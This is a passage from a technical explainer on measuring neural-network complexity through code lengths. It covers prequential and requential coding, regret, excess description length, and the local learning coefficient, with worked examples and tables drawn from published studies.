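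Coarse blocks usually make the area larger, because the sender encodes the later labels of a block with a network that has not learned from the earlier ones. If the sender in the example skipped the training run on 800 examples, the code would still be valid, but the last 800 labels would take about 0.7 bits each instead of 0.4, and the total would rise to 1,612 bits.

The blocks normally grow with the training set, because the loss falls quickly at first and slowly later. For MNIST, Blier and Ollivier trained on 8 images, then 16, then 32, up to 32,768 in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*. These training sets add up to about 65,500 images, so the estimate takes roughly as much compute as one ordinary training run with the same number of passes. Yang and colleagues use up to 40 blocks. With 40 blocks on 15,000 images, each training set is about 14% larger than the one before,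 and together the training sets are about eight times the size of the dataset. To save some compute, they make fewer passes over the smaller sets, from 40 for the smallest to 200 for the largest.

### Blier and Ollivier's comparison of codes

Blier and Ollivier tested whether deep networks compress their training labels once the description of the network is included. They compared several codes on MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. All code lengths assume the receiver already has the images.

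| Code | MNIST length | MNIST test accuracy | CIFAR-10 length | CIFAR-10 test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 199 kbit | 10% | 166 kbit | 10% |
| Two-part, 32-bit weights | over 8.6 Mbit | 98.4% | over 428 Mbit | 92.9% |
| Two-part, compressed weights | over 400 kbit | 98.4% | over 14 Mbit | 93.3% |
| Two-part, weights in a random subspace | over 9.28 kbit | 90% | over 92.8 kbit | 70% |
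| Variational | 22.2 or 24.1 kbit | 98.2% or 95.5% | 89.0 kbit | 66.5% or 61.6% |
| Prequential | 4.10 kbit | 99.5% | 45.3 kbit | 93.3% |

The two-part lengths come from other researchers' networks and are lower limits because they cover only the weights. The variational code is Hinton and van Camp's noisy-weight code. The table gives two values where the paper's figures conflict.

The prequential code shows that accurate networks can compress their data. The two-part codes with full or compressed weights do not show this, because they are longer than the labels themselves. The best MNIST network has eight convolutional layers, which hold about 1.2 million weights if the filters are the usual 3 × 3. Yet 4,100 bits, or 0.07 bits per label, are enough to convey all 60,000 labels and let the receiver reproduce the network.

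This success depends on the labels having a pattern, since random labels can't be compressed. A large network can still learn random labels perfectly, so perfect training accuracy isn't evidence of compression. When Blier and Ollivier tried the variational code on random labels, it ended up as long as the code without a model, and the weights carried no information. With the true labels, about half of the variational code's length described the weights.

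The poor result of the variational code is surprising, since its training procedure directly minimises the code length. Blier and Ollivier call the explanation an open problem but suggest three possibilities. The exact Bayesian code averages the predictions of all weight vectors. The variational code is longer by the divergence between the bell curves that training found for the weights and the posterior, which is the distribution over weights given by Bayes' rule once the labels are known. This divergence may be large because the optimiser failed to find the best bell curves, or because even the best ones fit poorly, as they treat the weights as independent. Alternatively, the exact Bayesian code, which nobody can compute for these networks, may itself be longer than the prequential one. Blier and Ollivier doubt that the choice of prior is the cause, because priors of different widths gave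 similar results.

The variational code was also shortest for small networks, which predict less accurately. The prequential code works with any training method, including the standard techniques that help large networks generalise. According to classical theory, the two-part, Bayesian and prequential codes should have nearly the same length on large datasets, but deep networks usually satisfy none of the assumptions behind this result.

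### What the total length bounds

The prequential length leaves out the learning algorithm. If T is a program that contains the architecture, the optimiser, the settings and the stopping rule, then Elmoznino and colleagues give the complete bound as

K(D) ≤ L_preq(D; T) + K(T)

up to a small constant. When both sides already have the inputs, D stands for the labels, and the program that prints them may use the inputs. The receiver also ends up with the trained network, so the same sum is an upper bound on the complexity of its weights and of its function, again given the inputs.

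The second term can easily be the larger one. The 4.10 kbits for MNIST are about 510 bytes. If the training script takes 5 kB in a programming language that already includes the deep-learning library, the learner accounts for nine tenths of the 5.5 kB bound. This bound is still much less than the 25 kB that the labels take without a model.

The 4.10 kbits also exclude the shared inputs, the MNIST images, which take 47 MB uncompressed. A receiver without them could not repeat the training, so we can learn little from this figure about the length of a self-contained description of the network. The modular-addition task avoids this problem because a very short program can list all pairs of numbers.

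A learner that already contains the labels has a prequential length of zero, but K(T) then has to account for all the information in the labels. Pretraining is a realistic version of this. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* points out that a pretrained network has already absorbed structure from other data, so it can adopt complex solutions after seeing fewer examples of the new task. If the receiver already has the pretrained network, this prior knowledge adds nothing to the code length. Otherwise the sender has to describe the network or the data it was trained on. A short code for a fine-tuned language model may therefore reflect its pretraining more than the simplicity of the new task.

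The total covers the labels and the network together, and the prequential regret is an attempt to separate the two.

### How training choices change the length

A prequential code length is a property of a learner and a dataset together. It can't be computed from the final weights alone, and two learners can have different lengths even if they end up making almost the same predictions. In *Sequential Learning Of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL*, for example, Bornschein, Li and Hutter (2022) superimposed three MNIST digits in red, green and blue, and used the red digit as the label. One network received only the red channel, while others also received one or both of the irrelevant channels. After training on 100,000 examples, results on held-out data did not clearly favor any of the networks. But the red-only network had a code about 430 bits shorter, because the others needed more examples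 to learn to ignore the irrelevant digits. Most of the difference arose within the first 2,000 examples.

When training stops can matter even more. Suppose we train the modular-addition transformer on 3,831 questions and then use it to encode the next 1,000 answers. Soon after it has fitted its training data, it still fails on unseen questions, so these answers would take about 6,800 bits, or more if the network is confidently wrong. After 40,000 passes, they would take less than a thousandth of a bit, given the test loss that Nanda and colleagues report. The architecture, data and data order are the same in both cases.

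Large networks have a related problem at the beginning of the sequence, when they overfit a handful of examples and make confident mistakes on the next ones. Blier and Ollivier found that after about 1,000 images, their best CIFAR-10 network encoded new labels in fewer bits than the code without a model, but it took about 5,000 images to make up for the extra bits it had used earlier. Researchers call this delay the catch-up phenomenon. One remedy is to let the sender choose the best of several networks for each block and transmit the choice, which reduced the length from 45.3 to 34.6 kbits. Keeping the same architecture and choosing only the number of training passes for each block, up to ten, gave 34.9 kbits. The choices take fewer than 50 bits, so almost a quarter of the original length was due to an unsuitable stopping time.

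Other refinements have effects of similar size. Bornschein and colleagues reduced the CIFAR-10 description length of one convolutional network from 46.7 to 33.6 kbits (converted from the natural-logarithm units in their paper) with three changes. They rescaled the layers' weights to a standard mean and variance, trained on slightly softened labels, and continually adjusted how confident the predictions were. The last change, which they call forward calibration, doesn't alter the network's answers, but it reduces the number of bits needed to correct the wrong ones.

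On the photograph collection ImageNet, they compared three sizes of the same kind of classifier, called ResNet:

| Network | Prequential length |
|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 3.39 Mbit |
| ResNet-50 | 3.19 Mbit |
| ResNet-101 | 2.84 Mbit |
| ResNet-50, settings tuned by hand | 2.78 Mbit |

The deeper networks have more weights but shorter prequential codes. On CIFAR-100, making a different network narrower also lengthened its code from the start of the sequence. So a measure based on the weight file and one based on prequential coding can rank networks in opposite orders. In this table, hand-tuning affected code length more than doubling the depth did, so the ranking also depends on how much effort went into tuning each network.

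Searching for good settings is legitimate. If a researcher tries 250 combinations from an agreed list, the sender needs only eight bits to specify which one to use. But the reported length is then the minimum over all attempts, so it tends to fall as the researcher tries more combinations. A fair comparison between two architectures should give both the same amount of search.

The code length also depends on the order of the data. Exact Bayesian prediction would give the same total in any order, but training by gradient descent does not. Suppose the CIFAR-10 images came sorted by class. With large blocks, the sender would have to encode the labels of thousands of cars using a network trained only on aeroplanes, which gives the label "car" almost no probability. With an update after every label, only the first few cars would take many bits. The sender also can't be allowed to choose the order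 after seeing the labels, because a sorted order would by itself reveal nearly all of them to the receiver. Bornschein and colleagues shuffle each dataset once at random and then keep the order fixed.

### Cheaper and steadier estimates

A single run gives a valid code, but the code's length depends partly on chance, especially when the training sets are small. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* therefore averages ten runs for each training set of up to 500 examples and three runs for each larger one, with different random subsets and seeds. Every run starts from new random weights and continues until the network stops improving. This takes so much computation that the experiments use only a small network with two hidden layers, on images of 32 × 32 pixels.

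Warm starts reduce computation by beginning each training run with the weights from the previous block instead of new random ones. With this method, Yang and colleagues measured 540 networks on subsets of CIFAR-10. A typical network took 6 to 12 hours on one A100 graphics processor, which adds up to 135 to 270 days of processor time. Warm starts can also change the result, because a network first trained on part of the data often generalises less well than one trained on all of it from scratch.

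Bornschein and colleagues compared the two approaches with a third, called replay, which trains the network continuously instead of retraining it at intervals. The network encodes a small batch of new examples, trains on them, and then trains again on earlier examples read back from storage. They tried 250 random settings for each method (100 on ImageNet) and recorded the shortest code each method produced for a given amount of computation. Replay gave the shortest codes at most levels of compute, but training from scratch did better at the highest levels on CIFAR-100. They suspect that the warm-start problem was the reason. Two code lengths may therefore differ because one was obtained with warm starts and the other from scratch, even if the architecture and data are the same.

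*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* describes a version that takes even less compute. It updates the current weights after each label and never retrains. Many large models already train in nearly this way, since they go through their data only once. As Finzi and colleagues note, the loss on a batch before the model trains on it is a next-item loss. One can therefore just add up the losses that the training program has already recorded. This doesn't work for later passes over the same data, because the model has already seen the labels by then.

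In-context learning removes the need for retraining. A sequence model such as a transformer reads labelled examples as part of its input and predicts the next label without changing its weights, so one pass over the sequence gives every term of the prequential sum. Elmoznino and colleagues show that this sum is exactly the total next-item loss that such models are usually trained to minimize. Most of the computation goes into the earlier training on many different datasets. The sequence model's weights are then part of the learner T, so a complete bound has to include them. Elmoznino and colleagues also found that current in-context learners can underfit and fail on unfamiliar tasks. For such a task, the code may be long even if a network trained in the ordinary way would learn the task quickly.

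## Can the model's share of a prequential code be separated from the data's?

A prequential code conveys the training labels and the trained network in one message. No part of that message describes the network alone, but one can estimate the network's share by subtracting what the labels would cost if the receiver already had the network. The remainder is the prequential regret:

R = L_preq − L̂, with L̂ = Σ −log₂ p_final(y_i | x_i)

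Here p_final stands for the predictions of the network trained on all n examples, so L̂ is that network's training loss summed over the dataset.

In the invented example from the previous section, 1,600 labels took 1,372 bits. If the final network encodes the same labels at an average of 0.3 bits each, they take 480 bits, and the regret is the difference, 892 bits. On a plot of next-item loss, the regret is the area between the staircase and a horizontal line at the final loss. Another 1,600 labels at 0.3 bits each would add 480 bits to the total code length but nothing to the regret. Subtracting the final network's code length therefore avoids the earlier problem that the total keeps growing after the network has stopped learning.

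### Is the remainder the size of the model?

Finzi and colleagues justify the subtraction with a theorem about Kolmogorov complexity called the symmetry of information. Apart from small terms, the shortest description of two objects together is as long as the shortest description of one of them plus the shortest description of the other given the first. For a dataset Z and a trained network P, this gives

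K(P) ≈ K(Z, P) − K(Z | P)

A receiver can decode both Z and P from the prequential code, so L_preq can replace the first term on the right. L̂ can replace the second, and the difference between them is the regret.

Finzi and colleagues give two reasons why this argument is not rigorous. One is that both code lengths are only upper bounds, so their difference is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the network's complexity. Suppose the true values are 1,000 and 600 bits, so that the network's complexity is 400. Code lengths of 1,100 and 900 would give an estimate of 200, while code lengths of 1,500 and 700 would give 800. Nobody can tell whether an estimate is too low or too high, because the true values are uncomputable.

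The other reason is that even if the estimate were right, the theorem would only show that some program of this length prints the network, and that program might take far longer to run than the training did. This matters to Finzi and colleagues because they limit the receiver's computing time, and the symmetry of information does not carry over to time-limited descriptions.

They also point out that a low regret can mean either that the network learned something simple or that it learned nothing. On very simple data the loss falls at once and then stays flat, so the area between the loss curve and the final loss is narrow. On random data the loss never falls, so there is no such area.

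At the other extreme, a network that fits its training labels perfectly has L̂ close to zero, so the regret is almost the whole prequential code. If Blier and Ollivier's MNIST network fits its training labels this well, nearly all of its 4.10-kbit code is the model's share. A network that memorised random labels for the same images would also fit them perfectly in the end, and its regret would be at least 199 kbits. The regret includes whatever the weights store about the training labels, whether or not it helps with new examples.

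### A theorem about expected regret

Yang and colleagues replace the heuristic argument with a theorem about a different description length. With the inputs held fixed, drawing the labels many times from their true distribution and training on each draw gives a distribution T over final weights, which they call the algorithm-induced distribution. A code based on T uses −log₂ T(θ) bits for the weights θ, so weights that training often produces get short codewords.

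If training is deterministic, the average length of this code is the entropy of T. If training uses random numbers that the sender and receiver don't share, a bits-back argument applies, as it did for Hinton and van Camp's noisy weights. The receiver recovers the random bits, so the net code length is the mutual information I between labels and weights, the number of bits by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The same expression holds when training is deterministic. Yang and colleagues prove that the expected regret is at least I if the network satisfies a condition.

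One can see what the condition does by splitting up the expected prequential length. On average the code takes H(Y) + D bits, where H(Y) is the entropy of the labels given the inputs, and D ≥ 0 is the extra cost of predictions that differ from the true distribution. The entropy of the labels is in turn I + H(Y|θ), where H(Y|θ) is the uncertainty about the labels that remains for someone who knows the weights, the inputs and the training procedure. Subtracting the final network's cost gives

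E[R] = I + D + (H(Y|θ) − E[L̂])

The regret is a bound on I if the bracket is not negative. Yang and colleagues require the slightly stronger condition that, in every case, the final network gives the training labels at least as high a probability as this informed observer would.

Yang and colleagues remark that the condition fails when the network underfits or strongly memorises. An underfitting network gives the training labels a low probability, so L̂ is large. Under strong memorisation, the weights nearly identify the labels, so the informed observer is almost certain of them, and the condition would require the network to give them an equally high probability. Yang and colleagues can't check the condition directly, because nobody can write down T for a real network.

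The failure under memorisation looks fairly harmless. By the equation above, the bound can be wrong by at most the average of L̂, which is small for a network that fits its training labels well. A greater difficulty is that the theorem bounds the mutual information, which cannot exceed the entropy of the labels given the inputs. In the modular-addition task the inputs determine the labels, so this entropy is zero, and the weights have a description length of zero both before and after grokking. This happens because the code assumes that the receiver already knows how the true labels arise.

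Yang and colleagues expect that in typical training many label sequences lead to the same weights, but this seems doubtful for weights stored as 32-bit numbers. Changing one label changes the gradients, and after thousands of updates at least one digit of one weight will almost certainly differ. The exact weights would then identify the labels, and the quantity I would equal the labels' entropy regardless of what the network had learned. In that case the theorem bounds the noise in the labels and gives little information about how complicated the network's function is.

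Yang and colleagues also derive a bound on test error from the expected regret, but the bound is vacuous. Their code must specify which m of the m + n examples were used for training, and there are C(m+n, m) ways to choose them. For a network without training errors, the bound allows b test errors if a random split would put all b errors among the n test examples with probability at least β. For b = n, this probability is 1/C(m+n, m), and β is always smaller than that, so the bound allows every test answer to be wrong, however small the regret is. The same calculation gives this result when there are training errors too.

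### Does regret predict generalisation?

Because Yang and colleagues can't verify the condition, they tested whether regret tracks the generalisation gap, the difference between a network's performance on training and test data. They used the 540 CIFAR-10 networks from the previous section and trained another 99 on all 50,000 training images of CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. They divided each regret by the number of labels.

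On CIFAR-10, the Pearson correlation (1 for a perfect straight-line relationship) between regret and the gap was 0.92 for both loss and classification error. An estimate of the mutual information between the training set and the weights correlated much less with the gap, at 0.25 for loss and 0.08 for error. The best competing measure, which adds information in the network's internal activations, reached 0.84 for loss and 0.72 for error. On CIFAR-100, the correlations between regret and the gap were again 0.9 or higher.

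The evidence is narrower than the number of networks suggests. The 540 networks cover 27 combinations of depth, weight decay and batch size, each trained with four seeds on each of five subsets of images. The 99 networks cover 33 settings with three repeats each. All are residual networks trained on small photographs. For CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues also left out networks with a training accuracy of 85% or less, following the study from which they took the competing measures.

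Three of the CIFAR-100 networks had negative regret, meaning their final training loss was higher than their average next-item loss. A description length can't be negative, so it can't be below the regret of these networks, and the theorem can't apply to them. They had strong weight decay and training accuracy below 25%, which puts them in the underfitting regime where the condition fails.

Part of the correlation follows from the definitions, because the regret and the gap in loss both subtract the final training loss. The regret per example is the average next-item loss minus the final training loss, and the gap is the test loss minus the final training loss. Suppose two networks both have an average next-item loss of 1.0 bits and a test loss of 0.8, but one ends with a training loss of 0 and the other with 0.3. Their regrets are 1.0 and 0.7, and their gaps are 0.8 and 0.5. The first network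 has a larger regret and a larger gap only because its training loss is lower.

The next-item losses from which it is subtracted are also closely related to test loss, since both are measured on examples the network has not yet trained on. With 40 blocks on 15,000 images, the last block contains about 12% of the labels, and the network that encodes it has trained on the other 88%. Roughly half of the labels are encoded by networks trained on at least half of the data. When networks fit their training sets perfectly, the correlation mostly shows that those with a low loss on new examples late in training also have a low test loss.

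The competing measures lack this advantage because none of them uses losses on unseen examples. A fairer comparison would include the loss on the last block minus the final training loss, which the published comparison omits. If this difference predicted the gap as well as regret did, regret's correlation with the gap would be no evidence that regret measures a description length. Regret may still be a practical way to estimate the gap without setting aside test data, but using it this way is a form of validation on held-out examples.

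### Subtracting the test loss instead

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* keeps the prequential code but subtracts the cost of n new labels under the final network:

EDL = L_preq − n × (test loss)

EDL stands for excess description length. It differs from regret by exactly the generalisation gap:

R = EDL + n × (test loss − training loss)

The following invented cases show the difference for 1,000 binary labels. All values are in bits and assume that memorising some labels doesn't affect predictions on new examples.

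| Labels and network | L_preq | Training cost L̂ | Cost of 1,000 new labels | Regret | EDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels, nothing memorised | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Random labels, all memorised | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Labels follow a rule, which the network learns | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| The rule with 11% of labels flipped, flips not memorised | 600 | 500 | 500 | 100 | 100 |
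| The same labels, flips memorised | 600 | 0 | 500 | 600 | 100 |

Regret includes the memorised labels, so it is closer to a measure of what the weights store. EDL leaves them out, which makes it closer to a measure of the stored information that is useful for new examples. Yang and colleagues object that EDL depends on a test set and so does not measure complexity from training alone.

EDL is non-negative on average if no training step raises the expected loss on new data. A very large learning rate can violate this condition, as can training long after the network has begun to overfit. For example, memorising random labels often makes a network confidently wrong on new inputs. Its test loss then rises above that of the networks from earlier in training, and EDL becomes negative. A negative EDL indicates that training has made predictions on new data worse, although it can't be the length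 of a message.

Under the same condition, the expected EDL per example equals the average loss on new data over the course of training minus the final loss. The average loss can't exceed the starting loss, so EDL per example is a lower bound on how much training improves the network in total, though the paper presents it as an upper bound. The two are equal only if the average loss equals the starting loss.

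A related measure, surplus description length, subtracts the lowest loss any network of the given architecture could reach. It is never smaller than EDL, and the difference per example shrinks to zero if the learner approaches the best possible loss as the dataset grows. EDL is more practical because one can measure the test loss, whereas the best possible loss is usually unknown.

Several toy models in the paper show what affects EDL. If a rule saves Δ bits per example but applies to only a fraction π of inputs, learning it contributes about πΔ bits per example. A network may therefore have learned a complicated rule for rare inputs and still have a low EDL. In another model, the network can generalise only after it has seen every concept in a set. With 100 equally common concepts, this takes about 520 random examples on average, and EDL rises fastest as coverage nears completion.

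A single binary label can also carry many bits. Suppose a learner considers 1,024 rules equally likely, and only one of them predicts "yes" for a certain input. If the label is "yes", the learner gave it a probability of 1/1,024, so it takes 10 bits to encode. The learner then knows the rule and makes no more errors, so EDL is 10 bits after one label. The paper's limit of one bit per binary label holds on average over the rules, but not for a surprising label like this one.

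EDL is meant to distinguish two effects of fine-tuning, the further training of a pretrained model on a specific task. Fine-tuning may bring out an ability the model already has or teach it a new one. In the first case, the paper predicts that EDL will be small and that EDL per example will fall as the dataset grows. In the second, EDL per example may rise at first. Some of the early change may come only from learning the answer format, so the paper recommends summing losses over the answer tokens alone.

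A low EDL is therefore as ambiguous as a low regret. The labels may follow a simple rule, the learner may have known the rule beforehand, or there may have been nothing to learn. EDL also depends on the training algorithm, as the prequential length does. Although EDL is a difference of code lengths, a receiver could not reconstruct the network from that number of bits.

### Requential coding

Qiu and colleagues avoid the subtraction by constructing a code for the network alone. They observe that a network's performance rarely depends on which examples it was trained on. The receiver doesn't need the original training data if other data from a similar distribution would produce an equally good network.

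The method uses two networks. The sender has a teacher, which usually trains on real data, and both sides have a copy of a student. Both networks must be generative, meaning that one can draw samples from them, as with a language model. Sender and receiver agree on the student's starting weights, the training procedure and a random seed, and then repeat these steps:

1. The shared seed and the current student determine a numbered list of candidate batches, drawn at random from the student's own distribution. Either side can generate any batch on the list.
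2. The sender compares the probabilities that teacher and student give to the candidates and picks one by a rule that makes the chosen batch a random draw from the teacher's distribution.
3. The sender transmits the number of the chosen batch.
4. The receiver generates that batch, and both sides train their copies of the student on it.
5. The sender trains the teacher further on real data. The receiver never needs the teacher.

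The simplest rule for picking a batch is rejection sampling. The sender goes through the list and accepts each candidate with a probability proportional to the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's. Batches that the teacher finds more likely than the student does are accepted more often. More efficient rules, known as relative entropy coding, bring the average cost of step t down to at most

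KL_t + 2 log₂(1 + KL_t) + 5.21 bits

where KL_t is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the teacher from the student for a whole batch. For a batch with a divergence of 10,000 bits, the other two terms add about 32. The length of the requential code is therefore close to the sum of the divergences over all steps.

Suppose, for example, that the student gives two possible sentences a probability of 1/2 each, while the teacher gives them 0.9 and 0.1. Sending a particular sentence using the student's probabilities takes one bit. The divergence is only 0.53 bits, because the receiver only needs a sentence drawn with the teacher's frequencies, not a particular one. If teacher and student agree completely, the divergence is zero, and the sender can always pick the first candidate. A prequential code would still need bits for the randomness of the real sentences.

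The saving depends on the data being partly unpredictable. For modular addition, the student could propose answers to questions that both sides know. An untrained student that gives each of the 113 answers the same probability diverges by 6.8 bits from a teacher that is certain of the right answer. The prequential code uses exactly the same number of bits to encode that answer. To save bits here, the sender would have to use teachers that are only slightly ahead of the student.

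A teacher close to the student adds few bits per step to the message but may not improve the student much. Qiu and colleagues give both networks the same architecture and starting weights, so the divergence is zero at the beginning. They average the teacher's weights over recent steps so that no bits are used to encode their random fluctuations. Occasionally, they also reset the teacher to the student's weights and train it on real data until it performs as well as it did before the reset. The new teacher is usually closer to the student, and because the student isn't updated during this time, the retraining adds nothing to the message.

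### How short are requential codes?

Qiu and colleagues tested the method on transformers with 100 million parameters, using text from OpenWebText and FineWeb and small grey-scale images from CIFAR-5M. Each student trained on 2 billion tokens (characters, word fragments or pixels). Storing the weights as 32-bit numbers would take 400 MB. The prequential codes were even longer because they also contain the data.

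Qiu and colleagues compared the requential codes with an idealised form of rounding that stores each weight in 4 bits, 50 MB in all, with no loss in performance. The requential code was shorter on all three datasets, and clearly shorter on OpenWebText and CIFAR-5M. Per token, it was one to two orders of magnitude shorter than the prequential code. Even the regret, which they include for reference although it is not a valid code, was well above the requential length.

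The 4-bit reference is generous because it ignores the some damage that real rounding does, but it is not the shortest weight-based code. Entropy coding and lower precision, as in the methods discussed earlier, could shorten it further. The two codes also describe different networks, since rounding is applied to an already trained network, whereas the requential code describes a student trained specifically to have a short code.

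Larger students needed fewer bits to reach the smallest model's final loss, and as size increased the code fell well below one bit per parameter. The models ranged from 1.7 to 247 million parameters on OpenWebText and CIFAR-5M, and from 14 million to a billion on FineWeb. Codes also got shorter at the same loss when Qiu and colleagues averaged the predictions of more networks, up to eight. A code with a fixed number of bits per weight would instead be longer for larger models and ensembles. But the comparison doesn't show that a larger network's function has a shorter program, because, as Qiu and colleagues note, part of the effect comes from the extra computation that sender and receiver do for larger models.

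Unlike regret, the requential length plus the length of a program for the learner is an upper bound on the Kolmogorov complexity of the student's weights. The prequential code also needs the learner's program to be added to give a bound on Kolmogorov complexity. For a language model, the receiver doesn't need any real inputs either. Because the code is valid, its length can also be used in a generalisation guarantee. With 2 billion training tokens from OpenWebText, the guaranteed loss fell from 1.51 to 1.38 nats per character (a nat is about 1.44 bits) as the model grew from 1.7 to 247 million parameters.

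The bound applies only to the student, which may differ from the teacher in its weights and predictions. To estimate the description length of an existing network, one has to use it as the teacher and accept the student as an approximation. This requires a new training run, whereas one can round the weights in any file without knowing how they were produced. If the teacher also has to be trained, measuring the code length takes about 2.33 times as much computation as ordinary training. If copies of the teacher were saved during its own training, measuring the code length takes only about a third more computation than ordinary training.

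These figures are for measuring the length, which only requires drawing batches from the teacher and adding up the divergences. Producing the message would take far longer, because the number of candidates the sender must examine grows as 2^KL. A batch of 500,000 tokens with a divergence of 0.01 bits per token would require about 2^5,000 candidates. Splitting the batch into small blocks makes encoding feasible but adds overhead for every block. Decoding takes about as long as ordinary training, because the receiver generates only the chosen candidates.

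The code length also never decreases during training. If the student learns something early and later forgets it, the code still includes those bits, even though the final weights may no longer contain the information. A long requential code may therefore reflect a long or wasteful training history, and a different teacher could lead to an equally good student with a shorter code. Qiu and colleagues leave open whether a better code could recover the bits used for forgotten information.

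### Regret and requential length across datasets

Finzi and colleagues use both estimates to measure what they call epiplexity. For a given dataset and limit on computation, they take the program that gives the shortest two-part code and define epiplexity as the length of the code's model part. Epiplexity is therefore a property of the dataset and the limit, and an individual trained network is only a candidate for that program.

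To estimate epiplexity, they train transformers of different widths and depths. Training a network with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, and using it to encode a dataset of M tokens takes another 2NM. At each point in a training run, they add the estimated length of the model to the length of the dataset when encoded with that model. Each run gives a curve of total code length against computation. For a given amount of computation, the best network is the one with the shortest total code, and the model's part of that code is the estimate of epiplexity.

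With few runs, the line through these lowest points is jagged, and a single network may appear best over a range of budgets when a slightly different size would have done better. Finzi and colleagues smooth the line by taking its lower convex hull (the shape of a string pulled tight underneath the curves) and keeping only the middle point from each run. They acknowledge that this smoothing, imperfect settings, and the restriction to one architecture and training method may all introduce errors, but they expect the errors to be too small to change their conclusions.

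In practice, their version of regret is closer to EDL. Most of their experiments use the final network's loss on fresh data, because computing its loss on all the training data would be slow. The two losses should be nearly equal, since they train for a single pass and the network has little opportunity to memorise. The losses would no longer be close after many passes over a small dataset.

Finzi and colleagues compared the two estimates on four groups of datasets: simulations of cellular automata (rows of cells that change according to a fixed local rule), easy induction tasks, hard induction tasks, and natural data. The regret was typically several times larger than the requential length. This makes sense if regret is treated as roughly the length of a requential code whose teacher is the final network from the first step on. An untrained student is far from that teacher, and each step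 adds bits for the whole distance between them. If the teacher improves along with the student, each step adds bits only for the distance between the student and the current teacher.

Within each group, the two estimates ranked the datasets similarly. They agreed less across groups, probably because the ratio between them depends on how the loss falls during training, which is similar for datasets of the same kind. Finzi and colleagues warn that the estimates may not correlate well for other data or training settings. They recommend regret for a rough ranking, especially when a compute-intensive training run has already produced a loss curve, and requential coding when accuracy matters. In their experiments, the requential estimate took 2 to 10 times as long because the teacher had to generate the student's training data.

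## What does the local learning coefficient measure, and how is it estimated?

A sender can round a network's weights more coarsely if the loss stays within the tolerance ε over a large region around them. The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how quickly this low-loss region shrinks as ε gets smaller. It comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which different weights can give the same function. In *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023), Lau, Furman and colleagues adapted Watanabe's coefficient, which describes a whole model, to a single trained network and proposed a way to estimate it.

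### How fast the low-loss region shrinks

In this section, L stands for a loss instead of a code length. Suppose the trained weights w* are a local minimum of L(w), the average loss on new data from the same source as the training data. Take a small ball around w*, and let V(ε) be the volume of the part where the excess loss, L(w) − L(w*), is below ε. Watanabe showed that for a broad class of smooth loss functions, as ε goes to zero,

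V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the LLC, which is always a rational number. The whole number m is its multiplicity, and c is a constant. If m = 1, halving ε divides the volume by 2^λ, so singling out the low-loss region within the ball takes λ more bits.

In the following examples, the trained weights are at zero and each weight ranges from −1 to 1.

| Excess loss | V(ε) | λ | m | V(0.01) | V(0.0001) |
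|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | πε | 1 | 1 | 0.031 | 0.00031 |
| w₁², with w₂ free | 4√ε | 1/2 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.040 |
| w₁²w₂² | 2√ε (log(1/ε) + 2) | 1/2 | 2 | 1.32 | 0.22 |
| w⁴ (one weight) | 2ε^(1/4) | 1/4 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.20 |

In the first row, the low-loss region is a disc of radius √ε. In the second, it is a strip along the whole w₂ axis, with w₁ between −√ε and √ε. In the third, the product w₁w₂ must lie between −√ε and √ε, so the region is a cross with arms along both axes. Adding up the cross's width along an arm gives the logarithm. In the last row, w can lie anywhere between −ε^(1/4) and ε^(1/4), which is a much wider interval than −√ε to √ε when ε is small.

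Because of the logarithm, reading λ off a plot can give the wrong value. When ε falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, the strip shrinks by a factor of 10, but the cross shrinks by a factor of only 5.9. Over this range, the cross seems to have an exponent of 0.39, although its λ is 1/2.

Statisticians care about λ because it affects Bayesian learning, which assigns a probability to every weight vector. If two regions of weights fit n training examples equally well, the one with the lower λ gets more of the probability, by a factor of about n raised to the difference in λ. With 10,000 examples and a difference of 2, the factor is 100 million. Lau and colleagues suspect that ordinary training similarly tends toward regions with lower λ, but nobody has proved this.

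### Why counting weights or flat directions is not enough

A model is regular if different weights always give different functions and the loss rises quadratically in every direction from its minimum. The low-loss region is then an ellipsoid whose axis lengths are proportional to √ε. With d weights, its volume is proportional to ε^(d/2), so λ = d/2. Sharper curvature narrows the ellipsoid but changes only the constant c. The modular-addition transformer has 227,000 weights, so if it were regular, its λ would be about 113,500 whether it had memorised the answers or learned the rule.

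Neural networks are singular, and their λ can be much lower than d/2. Deep linear networks are a simple example. They multiply the input by several weight matrices in a row, with nothing in between, so a single matrix could compute the same function. A single 100 × 100 matrix is a regular model with 10,000 weights, so its λ is 5,000. In 2024, Miki Aoyagi published a formula for the lowest λ among all optimal weights of a deep linear network. If the target matrix has rank 20, the formula gives 4,200 for a product of two 100 × 100 matrices, even though the product has twice as many weights as the single matrix. Lau and colleagues applied the formula to randomly chosen networks with 2 to 800 hidden layers and found that λ fell with depth, although the number of weights grew.

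Flat directions account for part of this. If the loss is constant along k independent directions and rises quadratically along all others, then λ = (d − k)/2, as for the strip. Graziani (2026) proves in *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* that this count is correct at certain points of polynomial networks, where k is the dimension of the architecture's symmetries. In general, the count gives only an upper limit. The loss w⁴ rises on both sides of zero, so it has no flat direction and the count gives 1/2, twice the true value. Counting only directions with a nonzero second derivative also fails, because the second derivative of w⁴ is zero at w = 0 and the count gives λ = 0.

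For a product of even powers, w₁^(2k₁) × w₂^(2k₂) and so on, λ is the smallest of the fractions 1/(2kᵢ), and m is the number of weights that share this minimum. Other loss functions need a change of coordinates that turns them into such products. For w₁² + w₂², setting w₁ = u and w₂ = uv gives u²(1 + v²). The factor u² alone would give 1/2, but the change of coordinates also scales areas by |u|, which raises the numerator from 1 to 2. So λ = 2/2 = 1, as in the table.

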